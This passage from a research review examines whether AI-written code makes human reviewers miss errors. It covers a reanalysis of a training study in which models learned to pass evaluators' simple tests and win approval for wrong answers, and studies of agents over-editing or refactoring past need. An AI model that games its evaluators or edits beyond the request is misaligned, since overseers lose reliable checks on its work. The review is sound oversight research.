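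The most serious problems were in reading comprehension. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut each one to a few hundred. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, without any of the passage. The model usually lacked the information to determine the right answer, and the reward could not depend on whether its argument was true to the text, so training could reward little more than plausibility.

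Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern for the general reward model, in which reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full passage to both models, switched to a newer language model that could fit it, and rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before it answered. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

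They also tested the new model and prompts with the passages cut short again and hidden from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore came from access to the passage, while the earlier decline depended on the older model, the older prompts or both.

The original researchers replied in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say the flaws in the reward were part of the design, they never instructed the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so, and cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper never mentions this choice. They add that judges in the earlier research the paper was meant to follow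 had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

Every reward model has flaws, so the reply is reasonable about flawed rewards in general. But a reward model without the passage can't check any quotations, whereas a person with the passage and three minutes can check at least one. The reading results are best taken as evidence about rewards that have almost no connection to the truth, which is a much narrower finding than one about ordinary RLHF.

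Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study in their rerun, so nobody knows how convincing the wrong answers were after the fixes. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be more misleading when it is wrong.

#### The limit on program length

The critique is particularly relevant to the complexity of the programs. The training setup cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A program that exceeded the limit would probably fail its tests and receive no reward. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this may have pushed the model toward dense code. Leaving out helper functions is an obvious way to save tokens. The researchers also suggest that a model given only part of a problem description might add complicated logic to cover cases it couldn't see.

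They did not repeat the programming training, and say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these issues explained most of the effect. They seem right about the rise in false acceptance, because a length limit alone wouldn't teach a model to pass the kinds of tests people write. This is less certain for the change in style, because the same training with a limit of several thousand tokens might have produced tidier programs, or much longer ones.

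### Separating complexity from the other changes

Wen and colleagues explain the programming result by two changes together. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code wrote tests instead, and the model had learned to pass simple tests. The second change alone could have raised the false acceptance rate, because an evaluator who relied on tests would approve a wrong program that passed them, even if the code was readable. Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

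The two measurements of style may also overlap. Merging helper functions into one block can raise that block's cyclomatic complexity without adding any logic. The four functions in the long shop program from the first section contain eight decisions in total, and none scores above 4. A single function with the same decisions would score 9. Some of the rise in complexity that Wen and colleagues found could therefore come from the missing helper functions.

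Unread lines probably don't explain the programming result, because a program of 384 tokens has perhaps 40 lines, which people can read in ten minutes. If the style of the code did harm, it did so by making errors harder to notice in lines that people had read. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, people had 45 seconds and the solutions kept getting longer, so they may well have run out of time before they reached the error.

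Training on correctness doesn't always have the effect Kirchner and colleagues found. In an additional experiment on 160 of the questions, Wen and colleagues replaced the approval-based rewards with rewards for true correctness. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less than before. Evaluators of programs became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better. For reading comprehension, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure.

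The results probably differ partly because the rewards depended on different amounts of the output. A full set of tests runs the whole program, which is also what the evaluator reads. In the maths experiment, the reward depended only on the final answer, so the model had no incentive to keep clear the working that people had to read. The same was true of the reading explanations. The experiments also differed in their models, tasks and amount of training, so this explanation remains untested. Wen and colleagues did not report whether programs from models trained on true correctness were any simpler, which would have helped to show whether complexity mattered.

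Neither group varied complexity on its own. Researchers could do this by writing one incorrect program in two ways, once with clear helper functions and once as a single block of nested conditions, so that both versions gave the same output for every input. Any difference in how often people approved the two versions would then come from how the code was written.

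## How much unneeded code AI systems write

The models in those training experiments were research versions that programmers never used. Much of what reviewers see comes from coding agents, AI systems that read a codebase, edit its files and run its tests with little help. Agents change more lines than developers do on the same tasks, although many of the extra lines are tests and documentation. Estimates of how much of the code itself is unneeded depend heavily on how researchers measure it.

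### Three ways to measure excess

Researchers can compare an AI's patch with a human one for the same task, or use static analysis software, which inspects code without running it. They can also delete part of the AI's patch and see whether anything required stops working.

These methods can disagree even on a small patch. Suppose the function `parse_date` crashes on an empty text, and the task is to make it return `None`, Python's value for "nothing". An agent submits this patch, with a plus sign marking each added line:

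```diff
 def parse_date(text):
+    if not isinstance(text, str):
+        return None
     text = text.strip()
     text = text.replace("/", "-")
+    if text == "":
+        return None
     year, month, day = text.split("-")
     return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
```

The agent also adds a two-line test in another file. A developer fixed the same bug with only the second pair of lines shown here. The agent's patch is three times as long as the developer's, or twice as long not counting the test.

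Static analysis finds little wrong with the function. Its cyclomatic complexity is 3, compared with 2 for the developer's version, and a tool has no basis for flagging the first check as redundant, because it is valid code that can run. Deleting each check in turn gives a third result, that half of the added code is unneeded, because the task's test fails without the second check but still passes without the first.

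Even then, the first check may be needed. If other parts of the program pass in `None` for missing dates, it prevents a crash that no test covers. But it could also hide mistakes, because a caller who accidentally passes the number 20260101 now gets `None` instead of an error.

Deleting code one piece at a time can also miss excess, because it doesn't find parts that could be written more simply. In the long shop program from the first section, removing `ships_free` breaks the program because `shipping_fee` calls it. The function would therefore count as needed, although the five-line version works without it.

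### Deleting code and rerunning the tests

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) applied the deletion method to 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, all using GitHub's Copilot CLI as the agent. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, and DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. (The date bug is a variation on an example in their paper.)

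The researchers split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. They undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests, then did the same with the developers' own patches. They did not check edits to test files this way, so "extra edits" in the table means all edits to test files plus any other blocks they could undo without making the task's tests fail.

| | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
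|---|---|---|
| Successful agent patches | 6,728 | 932 |
| Unneeded code units in the average agent patch | 11.3% | 20.3% |
| Unneeded code units in the average developer patch | 13.6% | 21.5% |
| Share of agents' extra edits that were tests | 61% | 26% |
| Share that were documentation | 13% | 12% |
| Share that were code | 21% | 58% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. Without test files, the ratio was 1.09, and for code alone it was 0.86. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers, and four showed no significant difference. The three that left more were all versions of Google's Gemini Flash.

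The results were less favourable on the longer DeepSWE tasks, where no model was significantly better than the developers at avoiding unneeded code. Models that solved more of these tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code (a correlation of 0.59), but there was no such relationship on SWE-bench Verified.

The 11% is an average over patches, which understates the excess. A patch with only one code unit always counts as fully needed, because undoing that unit removes the whole fix. Of 14,591 code units pooled from the agents' patches, 3,753 (26%) weren't needed to pass the tests. The pooled figure for developers' patches was 33%.

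Many of the added tests are useful, though a reviewer may still have to read them. When the researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the projects' existing tests in the same files. But the agents' tests caught 73% of the bugs planted in needed code and only 31% of those in unneeded code, so they are more likely to miss an error in unneeded code.

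#### Code that the tests don't need

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI contributions, and many of the rejections were for functional errors, not style. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would. The rejection rate is therefore weak evidence about needless complexity, but it does show that tests miss things maintainers care about.

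Goel and colleagues tried to fill this gap with extra checks. For each unneeded unit, a language model wrote short scripts that called the changed code. The researchers ran these scripts on the agent's full patch, on the patch without the unit, and on the developer's patch. They did this for 3,559 units:

| Effect of the unneeded unit | Share |
|---|---|
| Changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch | 35.5% |
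| Changes behaviour that the developer's patch leaves alone | 44.6% |
| Changes behaviour, with mixed results or no match to either version | 8.5% |
| No detectable effect | 11.5% |

Only the last group resembles the dead code in the shop program. The other 89% does something, so a reviewer can't safely skip it. For the largest group, the reviewer has to decide whether anyone wanted the change.

These checks also reverse the comparison with developers. If code counts as needed when it does something the developer's patch also does, the unneeded share falls to 7.5% for agents and 3.0% for developers. By this standard, 12 models did worse than the developers and none did better. But the standard favours developers because their patches define it. A developer's code passes if it has any effect, while an agent's code must have the same effect as the developer's. When any change in behaviour counted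 as a sign that code was needed, agents came out slightly ahead again, at 2.2% unneeded, so the data don't support a firm ranking either way.

Little of the unneeded code was left over from debugging. Of the 3,987 unneeded code units, only 154 (about 4%) came from steps where the agent was exploring or reproducing the problem, while 83% came from writing the fix itself. The researchers also tested ways to remove unneeded code after the agent had finished. They have not yet had people judge the flagged code, so nobody knows how much of it a reviewer would want removed.

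### Why another analysis found more excess

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also studied successful patches on SWE-bench Verified, but their results look much worse. They report them in *Position*, a paper arguing that research on coding agents neglects the people who use them. They removed test files, newly created files and anything not written in Python, then divided the length of each agent's patch by the length of the human one. The models' patches were consistently longer on average, and newer models tended to have higher ratios. For every model, more than 15% of patches were over 1.5 times as long as the human version.

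Two AI judges then explained why the longer patches were longer. A patch could have several causes:

| Cause | Meaning | Share of longer patches |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose implementation | The same fix in more code | About 60% |
| Scope creep | Changes beyond the reported problem | 50–65% |
| Defensive code | Checks or error handling that the human patch lacks | 20–30% |
| Excessive documentation | Added comments and explanations | 20–30% |
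| Over-engineering | Unneeded abstractions | About 10% |

These percentages cover only patches that were longer than the human ones, so they don't show how often agents write excess code. The prompt also told the judges to assume the human patch was "minimal, optimal" and to give at least one reason for the extra length, so a judge could not answer that the agent had sensibly handled a case the developer forgot. The assumption is doubtful, given how much of the developers' code wasn't needed to pass the tests.

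Part of the contrast comes from the use of averages. If nine patches match the human length and the tenth is 11 times as long, the average ratio is 2, although the typical patch is no longer than the human one. Goel and colleagues reported medians, which a few very long patches barely affect. The two groups also used different agents and sets of models, and Wang and colleagues included comments in their measure of length.

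The most important difference between the methods is probably what each can detect. Suppose an agent writes a six-line loop where a developer would call one existing function. Comparing it with the human patch shows five extra lines, but the deletion method counts the whole loop as needed because the fix fails without it. If verbose implementation is as common as the judges thought, the deletion results miss much of the excess. Defensive code and scope creep are easier to delete, so the two methods should agree more closely on those.

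### Agents that keep editing clean code

Both analyses gave the agent a specific problem to fix, and so a point at which to stop. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) removed that stopping point by asking agents to refactor code, which means improving its structure without changing what it does. The agents worked on 50 small, tidy Java programs of 13 to 229 lines and 10 larger student projects that had received high grades. An AI playing an inexperienced developer asked for more refactoring ten times in a row, and was not allowed to suggest what to change or why.

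Agents running on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On the small programs, Claude Opus 4.8 first declined to edit at about the third turn on average, while the GPT models usually kept editing until the tenth turn or close to it. Before first stopping, the models changed between 8 and 31 times as many lines as the original program contained. This figure measures total rewriting rather than the length of the final program, so a line that is added, deleted or edited in five turns counts five times. On the larger projects, the total was between 0.5 and 0.9 times the original size.

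Most of the benefit came from the first turn. Standard measures of complexity and maintainability improved sharply and then levelled off, while the number of connections between classes, the larger building blocks of Java programs, kept rising. The agents also added far more than they removed. On the small programs, GPT-5.4 added an average of 48 classes, methods and similar elements and deleted 16, including some it had added earlier.

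After first leaving a small program unchanged, Opus 4.8 responded to later requests by changing code totaling another 6.7 times the program's original length. On the student projects, it edited the code in 72% of the turns in which its text indicated that no change was needed.

Jiang and colleagues describe their simulated user as "semi-adversarial", and the agents were doing what that user asked. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much excess agents write when they have a clear task. They are more relevant to people who can't judge the code themselves and keep asking for improvements. More specific requests didn't solve the problem, since a simulated expert who gave concrete directions got even more rewriting before the first stop. It usually made sense for a reviewer to stop after one pass.

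### Larger changes at Google

Benchmarks leave out most of what happens when programmers use AI at work. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) studied 3.52 million code changes that Google programmers submitted between April 2025 and April 2026. Google's tools recorded the origin of code as people wrote it, so the researchers didn't have to guess which parts came from AI. The AI share rose from 29% to 69% over the year.

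The 3.52 million changes cover all of the company's main languages. The detailed comparison covers only C++, with about 350,000 changes that went through review:

| Median | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 89 | 33 |
| Files changed | 3 | 2 |
| Share that was new code | 83% | 60% |
| Lines per function | 11 | 15 |
| Cyclomatic complexity per function | 3 | 3 |

The sizes of AI-written and human-written changes overlap a good deal. The middle half of AI-written changes ran from 27 to 230 lines, and the middle half of human-written ones from 8 to 122. If one change of each kind were picked at random, the AI-written one would be larger about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. For the complexity of single functions, the figure is 49%, almost an even chance.

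In terms of the first section's simple model of review, with AI, Google's reviewers had more lines to read in each change, but the lines were not noticeably more intricate by this measure. The difference in size doesn't show that the extra lines were needless, because programmers may have used AI for bigger jobs, such as writing new features instead of adjusting old ones.

Static analysis found no general excess of clutter in AI-written code. For the same amount of code, AI-written changes drew slightly fewer warnings than human ones about dead or redundant code (0.97 times as many) and tangled control flow (0.92 times), but more about wasteful copying of data (1.39 times). They also had about twice as many loops and fewer calls to standard library functions, much like `add_up` in the long shop program, which rebuilds Python's `sum`. Such code works, and a tool that looks for unused lines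 would not flag it, but it can use more computing resources. Over the year, processor use grew about 5% more in functions written mostly by AI than in human-written ones, and memory use about 8% more.

#### More friction in review

AI-written changes also took more work to review. A blocking thread is a reviewer's objection that the programmer has to resolve before submitting the change.

| | AI-written changes relative to human-written ones |
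|---|---|
| Blocking threads | 1.92 times |
| Comments | 1.39 times |
| Rounds of review | 1.24 times |
| Time until merged | 1.19 times |
| Failed builds | About 1.3 times |
| Reverts | About 0.9 times |

The study is observational, and these ratios don't adjust for differences between the changes. The median AI-written change was 2.7 times as large as the median human-written one, which could alone explain the extra comments. Task difficulty, the programmer's experience and the team's reviewing habits could also differ between the two groups. The data pool a year of tools and models, from simple autocompletion to agents, so they can't show whether the newest models cause more or less friction.

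Friction is also different from missed errors, because reviewers comment only on what they notice, and the false acceptance rate depends on what they miss. More comments could mean that AI-written code has more problems, that reviewers distrust it and read it closely, or that there is more of it.

Reverts come closer to measuring missed errors, because programmers often revert a change after finding that it broke something. Tran and colleagues take the lower revert rate as a sign that reviewers and automatic checks catch serious mistakes in time. That is plausible, but new code may also be less likely to disturb existing features, and programmers don't revert errors they haven't discovered. The researchers also looked for signs that tired or overtrusting reviewers let inefficient AI-written code through. They found no clear link between the length of a review or its number of rounds and whether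 such code survived.

#### Feedback on specific weaknesses

The researchers also tested whether an agent could avoid the inefficiencies they had found. They took 50 C++ functions with at least one inefficiency warning, removed the code inside each, and asked the agent to write it again. One prompt gave only the task, another added general feedback, and a third named the specific kinds of inefficiency to avoid. They repeated the test three times with each prompt.

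The original functions averaged 1.28 warnings. The agent's versions averaged 1.26 with the plain prompt, 1.22 with general feedback and 1.12 with specific feedback, which is 11% fewer than with the plain prompt. A score for speed and memory use rose from 0.29 to 0.39. A score of 0.5 means the code is as efficient as the original, so even the best versions were less efficient on average than the originals. The feedback was about wasteful operations, not length or readability, so the experiment doesn't show that similar prompts would make code easier to review.

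### Single functions and whole projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Kästner and colleagues, 2025) found that open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor sped up in the short term but became more complex in the long term. A project can become more complex because it has more code or because its code is more tangled, and the tangling matters more to someone reviewing a single patch.

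Earlier models wrote much simpler functions than people did. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* covers GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, and two early coding models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. Its Python results are similar to the Java results given in the first section. The AI-written Python functions had an average complexity of 1.8 to 2.5, compared with 4.0 for the human ones, and were 4.5 to 6.9 lines long, compared with 12.7. At Google, where the tools were newer and the language was C++, AI-written functions were still a little shorter than human ones but no longer simpler.

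The older comparison may make the AI versions look better than they are. Egli and Balebako (2026) point out in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* that each model received only a short description and the first line of a function, which gives its name and inputs, while the original programmer was writing code for a real project. They add that comparisons of human and AI code have reached contradictory results.

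Some of the short functions were probably incomplete. The Qwen model's code for 285,249 Python functions drew 213,264 warnings about unused inputs. The inputs came from the human versions, which presumably used most of them. A function that ignores some of its inputs may be short and have few branches because it does only part of the job, in which case it is not a minimal sufficient solution.

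## Whether complex code makes human reviewers miss more defects

In controlled experiments, reviewers find a smaller share of the defects in large changes than in small ones. People also misread some short, obscure pieces of code more often than plainer code that does the same thing. But the usual complexity scores are much better at predicting how long people take to understand code than whether they understand it correctly. Few experiments have separated needless complexity from the complexity a task requires.

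### What a reviewer does

A reviewer works to understand the change, traces what the code does, compares that with what it should do, and decides whether to approve the change. In practice these steps overlap.

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes eye-tracking experiments in which reviewers read through all the code before going back to the details. Those who spent too little time on the first pass took longer to find the defect. A larger change makes the first pass longer, and edits scattered over many files give the reviewer more to remember.

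Each branch makes code harder to trace because the reviewer has another case to follow. Poor names also make tracing harder. A reader can often assume for the moment that a function called `shipping_fee` does what its name suggests, but has to open one called `process2` to find out what it does. *First Come First Served* cites eye-tracking research in which readers looked longer at rare words and long words in code.

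In the third step, the reviewer also has to check any extra behaviour against the task. Most of the unneeded code that Goel and colleagues found in agents' patches adds this kind of work.

Reviewers can find some defects only by comparing two parts of the code. Suppose users can drag a table column to a new position. One function expects the old position first and the new position second, but the code that calls it passes them in the opposite order. Each part looks reasonable on its own, so the reviewer has to remember the order from one while reading the other.

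### Larger changes

*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, describes an experiment that used this defect with 50 participants, 46 of them professional developers. Each reviewed one small code change and then two large ones, all from an open-source text editor that none of the participants had worked on. The researchers had added defects to the code and set no time limit.

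| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Total cyclomatic complexity | 12 | 57 | 83 |
| Defects | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Average share of defects found | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Average review time, in minutes | 8.5 | 23.9 | 26.9 |
| Time per line, in seconds | 16 | 3 | 7 |

Some defects are harder to find than others, so the researchers also compared how often reviewers found a single type, swapped arguments. Of the 25 people who reviewed change A right after the small change, 19 (76%) had found the swap in the small change. Only 9 (36%) found one of the two swaps in change A, and 8 (32%) found the other. Nobody who had missed the swap in the small change found either swap in change A.

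In the first section's simple model, length does no harm if the reviewer has time to read everything. These reviewers could take as long as they liked, but they spent much less time on each line of the large changes. Reviewers can therefore limit their own attention even when they have enough time. Those who spent longer found more defects, about one extra for every 15 minutes, but this may be because careful people are both slower and better at finding defects. The times per line are only a rough guide, because much of change A was moved code, which is quick to skim.

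The experiment doesn't show whether size or complexity made reviewers miss more defects in the large changes. Change A was twice as long as change B, and change B had more branches and a more difficult algorithm, but people found the same share of defects in both. The small change always came first, so tiredness could also have contributed, although people found the swaps in change A about equally often whether it was their second or third review. Another 37 people, who had done worse than the others on the small change, dropped out during the large reviews, so the results may understate how much ordinary reviewers struggle.

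The large changes also needed their extra lines because they did bigger jobs. A reviewer who misses 65% of the defects in a change with nine defects will usually still find one and send the change back. The results apply more directly to a change with a single serious bug, because a reviewer who misses that bug will approve the change.

#### Remembering several parts at once

Baum and colleagues also tested participants' working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, by having them remember letters while doing arithmetic. Participants with higher scores tended to find more of the defects that required combining several parts of the code (a correlation of 0.24), but not more of the others (a correlation of −0.01).

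This suggests one way that needless structure could hide an error. If a programmer spreads a simple rule over several functions or files, a reviewer may have to compare two places to see a mistake that was once visible in one. Splitting code up doesn't always have this effect, since a reader can check a well-named helper function by itself. The participants' results don't establish that overload caused the misses in the large changes. If it had, the increase in size should have hurt people with low scores most, and the researchers found no clear sign of that. The reviewers may just have put in less effort than the large changes needed.

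#### Where in the change the error is

The file-order experiment described in the first section used a bug much like the one in the shop program. According to a comment, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get a 10% discount, but the code below it tested for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The participants reviewed five files of 44 to 63 lines each and did not know that the researchers had planted bugs.

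When the file with this bug came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. For the second bug, a missing instruction that made the program run on into the wrong case, the figures were 52% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the first file was on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1.

About half of the participants missed a boundary error even though a comment just above it gave the correct rule. Comments may still help, since the experiment had no version without a comment, but they don't make such errors obvious.

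Unneeded files could make reviewers miss an error by pushing the file that contains it further down the list. According to Bacchelli (2022), reviewers start with the first file in more than half of reviews. In *Breaking the Alphabet*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) surveyed 1,355 developers, and 64% were concerned that the usual alphabetical order might make them miss bugs. But people may not notice when this happens to them. In *First Come First Served*, 73% of participants said that the position of the discount bug had not affected whether they found it.

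Showing the parts of a code change in a better order might help reviewers find defects, but the evidence is weak. Baum and colleagues had each participant review two large changes, one in a better order, with related pieces closer together, and one in a worse order. The median reviewer found 10.1 defects an hour with the better order and 7.0 with the worse one, but the results varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant.

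Checklists are another way to help reviewers without changing the code. *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such guidance improves reviewing, and the Swiss research magazine Horizons reported that checklists can help reviewers search for errors more efficiently. A checklist tells reviewers what to look for, so it should help more with familiar mistakes than with code they can't follow.

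### Short code that people misread

To isolate the effect of obscurity, researchers need two pieces of code that do the same thing and differ only in how they are written. Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, ran an experiment of this kind. They looked for "atoms of confusion", the smallest patterns in the programming language C that make people misjudge what a program does. Here is an example of the kind of code involved:

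```c
b = a++;
```

If `a` is 4, this line sets `b` to 4 and then raises `a` to 5. Someone who thinks the increase happens first will expect `b` to be 5. The following version has the same effect and leaves less room for the mistake:

```c
b = a;
a = a + 1;
```

The researchers collected 19 candidate patterns from programs deliberately written to be hard to read for a contest. They wrote 63 pairs of snippets, averaging four lines per snippet, with one of the patterns in one snippet and a plainer equivalent in the other. Each of 73 participants worked out by hand what 84 of the snippets would print. For 15 of the 19 patterns, people made significantly more mistakes with the obscure version.

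Both versions behave identically, so this is good evidence that the way code is written can cause people to misunderstand it. It supports the simple model's assumption that errors are harder to notice in intricate code. It doesn't support making code as short as possible, since the longer version in the example above is clearer.

Predicting what four lines will print is very different from reviewing a patch. A second experiment, with 43 participants, used larger programs from the contest, with and without the confusing patterns. *Atoms of Confusion* (Gopstein, 2017) concludes from both experiments that small patterns can cause large gaps in understanding. However, few programmers review code as obscure as a contest entry.

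Correct answers can also be misleading. In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020) listened to 14 programmers talk through the same kind of snippets. Some got the right answer without understanding the code, and some went wrong because of a part of the snippet unrelated to the pattern. A reviewer could likewise approve a correct patch for bad reasons and then approve a faulty one for the same reasons.

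It is also unclear how often this confusion leads to bugs in finished software. Earlier research on C and C++ found more bugs where these patterns were present. But *Reevaluating the Defect Proneness of Atoms of Confusion in Java Systems* (Shi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) found that the patterns made no difference in open-source Java projects. Programmers may misread a line at first but catch the problem later by testing or rereading, and some of the confusing patterns in C don't exist in Java.

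### Whether complexity scores predict understanding

Researchers can't run an experiment on every program, so they often use complexity scores as a substitute. These scores are useful for studying oversight only if people understand high-scoring code less well.

Cyclomatic complexity counts decisions but doesn't measure how they are arranged. In 2017 SonarSource introduced a score called Cognitive Complexity to fix this. It adds 1 for each break in the straight-line flow of a function, such as a loop or a condition, and adds more when one is inside another. The function `add_up` in the long shop program has a condition, a loop inside it, and another condition inside the loop. They count for 1, 2 and 3, so the score is 6. If the three came one after another, the score would be 3, but the cyclomatic complexity would still be 4.

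*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) checked the Cognitive Complexity score against about 24,000 measurements of how well people understood 427 code snippets, taken from ten earlier experiments.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average correlation with Cognitive Complexity | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
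| Correct answers | 6 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings of how easy the code was to understand | 4 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |

People spent longer on code with high complexity scores and found it harder, but they answered questions about it almost as accurately. Muñoz Barón and colleagues think the extra time probably made up for the difficulty. If so, complexity mainly slows reviewers down when they have enough time, but leads them to miss errors when they are in a hurry or lose patience.

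The weak correlation with accuracy may not hold for very complex code or for finding defects. Most of the snippets were simple, with a median score of 4 or less in nine of the ten experiments, and most of the tasks involved predicting output or answering questions. Only one experiment involved finding a bug, and its data covered how long people took, not how many bugs they missed.

Older measures have done worse. Muñoz Barón and colleagues summarise a study in which Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 measures, including the number of lines, cyclomatic complexity and the readability of comments, with 63 professional developers. No single measure captured how well the developers understood the code, though a later analysis of the same data found that combinations of measures had a small but significant relationship with understanding. According to *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility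 Prediction (2025)*, another group used measures such as cyclomatic complexity to predict how long people would take to understand code, and was off by about 30% on average.

Muñoz Barón and colleagues also describe an exam for beginners in Java, in which students did worse at working out what code would print when its cyclomatic complexity was higher. Cyclomatic complexity had no significant relationship with how well they could explain in words what the code was for. Both tasks resemble steps in a review. Branches may make behaviour harder to trace without making the purpose harder to grasp, though the programs in the exam were very short.

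Readability scores, which usually come from people's opinions of how easy code is to read, also don't show why a program is hard to read. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design (2026)* compared AI-written and human-written code on 2,735 tasks and found that the two were about equally readable overall but had different kinds of readability problems.

The complexity figures in earlier sections therefore can't show, on their own, how many errors reviewers miss. At Google, AI-written functions had the same median complexity as human-written ones, but reviewers may still miss more errors in them. The rise in complexity that Wen and colleagues measured isn't enough to explain why their evaluators approved more wrong programs.

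### Reviewing AI-written code

For AI-written code, researchers have more data on how long reviews take than on which defects reviewers miss. Reviewers' confidence is a separate measure from both, because a reviewer can be quick and confident and still miss defects.

Findings on review time conflict. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, cite records from more than 10,000 developers in which teams that used AI heavily spent 91% longer reviewing each set of changes. On public GitHub projects, however, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that changes written by agents were merged several times faster than human ones and drew less discussion. A fast merge can mean that the change was easy to check, or that nobody checked it. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged changes by agents had no human review. By early 2026 that share had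 fallen close to the usual level for human changes, about 14%.

Even the direction of these trends depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40% of the agents' changes, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. None of these figures measure how many bugs reviewers missed.

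In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) argues that reviewers of AI-written code are likely to be overconfident. Programmers who don't understand a system usually find out when they try to change it themselves and fail, but a reviewer can approve an agent's change without finding out. Psychologists have also found that people overestimate how well they can explain how everyday things such as sewing machines work, and Spinellis thinks the same could apply to code. The argument is plausible, but Spinellis presents no new data on reviewers. The argument also concerns how convincing the code looks, so it would apply to simple code as much as to complex code.

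Longer reviews don't necessarily catch more defects. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators approved more wrong programs after the model was trained, even though they spent slightly longer on each program.

None of this research isolates the effect of unneeded code. Researchers could measure that effect by removing the unneeded code from some copies of real patches, planting the same bug in every copy, and recording reviewers' time, confidence and missed errors separately.

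### Whether AI reviewers make human reading unnecessary

If people struggle to read all the code, developers could have other models review it instead. An AI reviewer doesn't get bored during a long review, and it can run the code as well as read it. This somewhat weakens the concern about complexity, because even if complex code made people miss many more defects, that would matter less if people no longer had to find them.

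Shen and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that uses AI to review every change, tested this in November 2026. They took 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework, all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Stricter tests, followed by a check of the results, showed that 55 were wrong. Three models from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family then reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that affects how much work a model does before it answers. The models had the problem description and the whole codebase, and could write and run their own tests.

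| Model | Wrong patches approved, low → high effort | Correct patches rejected, low → high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% → 45% | 6% → 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% → 49% | 6% → 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% → 51% | 6% → 11% |

Even the best setting approved 45% of the wrong patches, which were especially hard to catch because they had already passed one set of tests. Usually, about one in six Django patches that pass those tests is wrong. At that rate, a review by Opus at high effort lowers the share of wrong patches from 17% before review to 9% among those it approves, which is a worthwhile gain for 12 cents a review.

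In many of these approvals, the reviewer had noticed the problem but decided it wasn't a reason to reject the patch. Across all models and settings, the reviewers approved wrong patches 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, the comments described the defect that made the patch wrong, and in 64 more they described part of it.

That decision was sometimes reasonable. The stricter tests came from the official fix, which may do things nobody asked for. The researchers later had Opus 5.5, one of the three models they were testing, compare the stricter tests with the original requests. It judged that the request clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the wrong patches and did not require it for 32. Most of the rest were unclear. Opus at high effort approved 1 of the 6 and 17 of the 32. No person checked these judgements, and six patches are too few for a reliable error rate.

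AI reviewers can take over much of the tracing, which leaves people mainly to decide what the software should do. They have to judge whether a difference in behaviour matters, which the request often doesn't specify. To judge this well, they need to read the reviewer's comments as well as its verdict. The AI reviewers rejected wrong patches in 41% of their reviews. Including approvals that fully described the defect raises the total to 64%. Reading the comments also takes time, and some will be false alarms. Shen and colleagues can't say how many, because they didn't analyse the comments on correct patches that the models approved.

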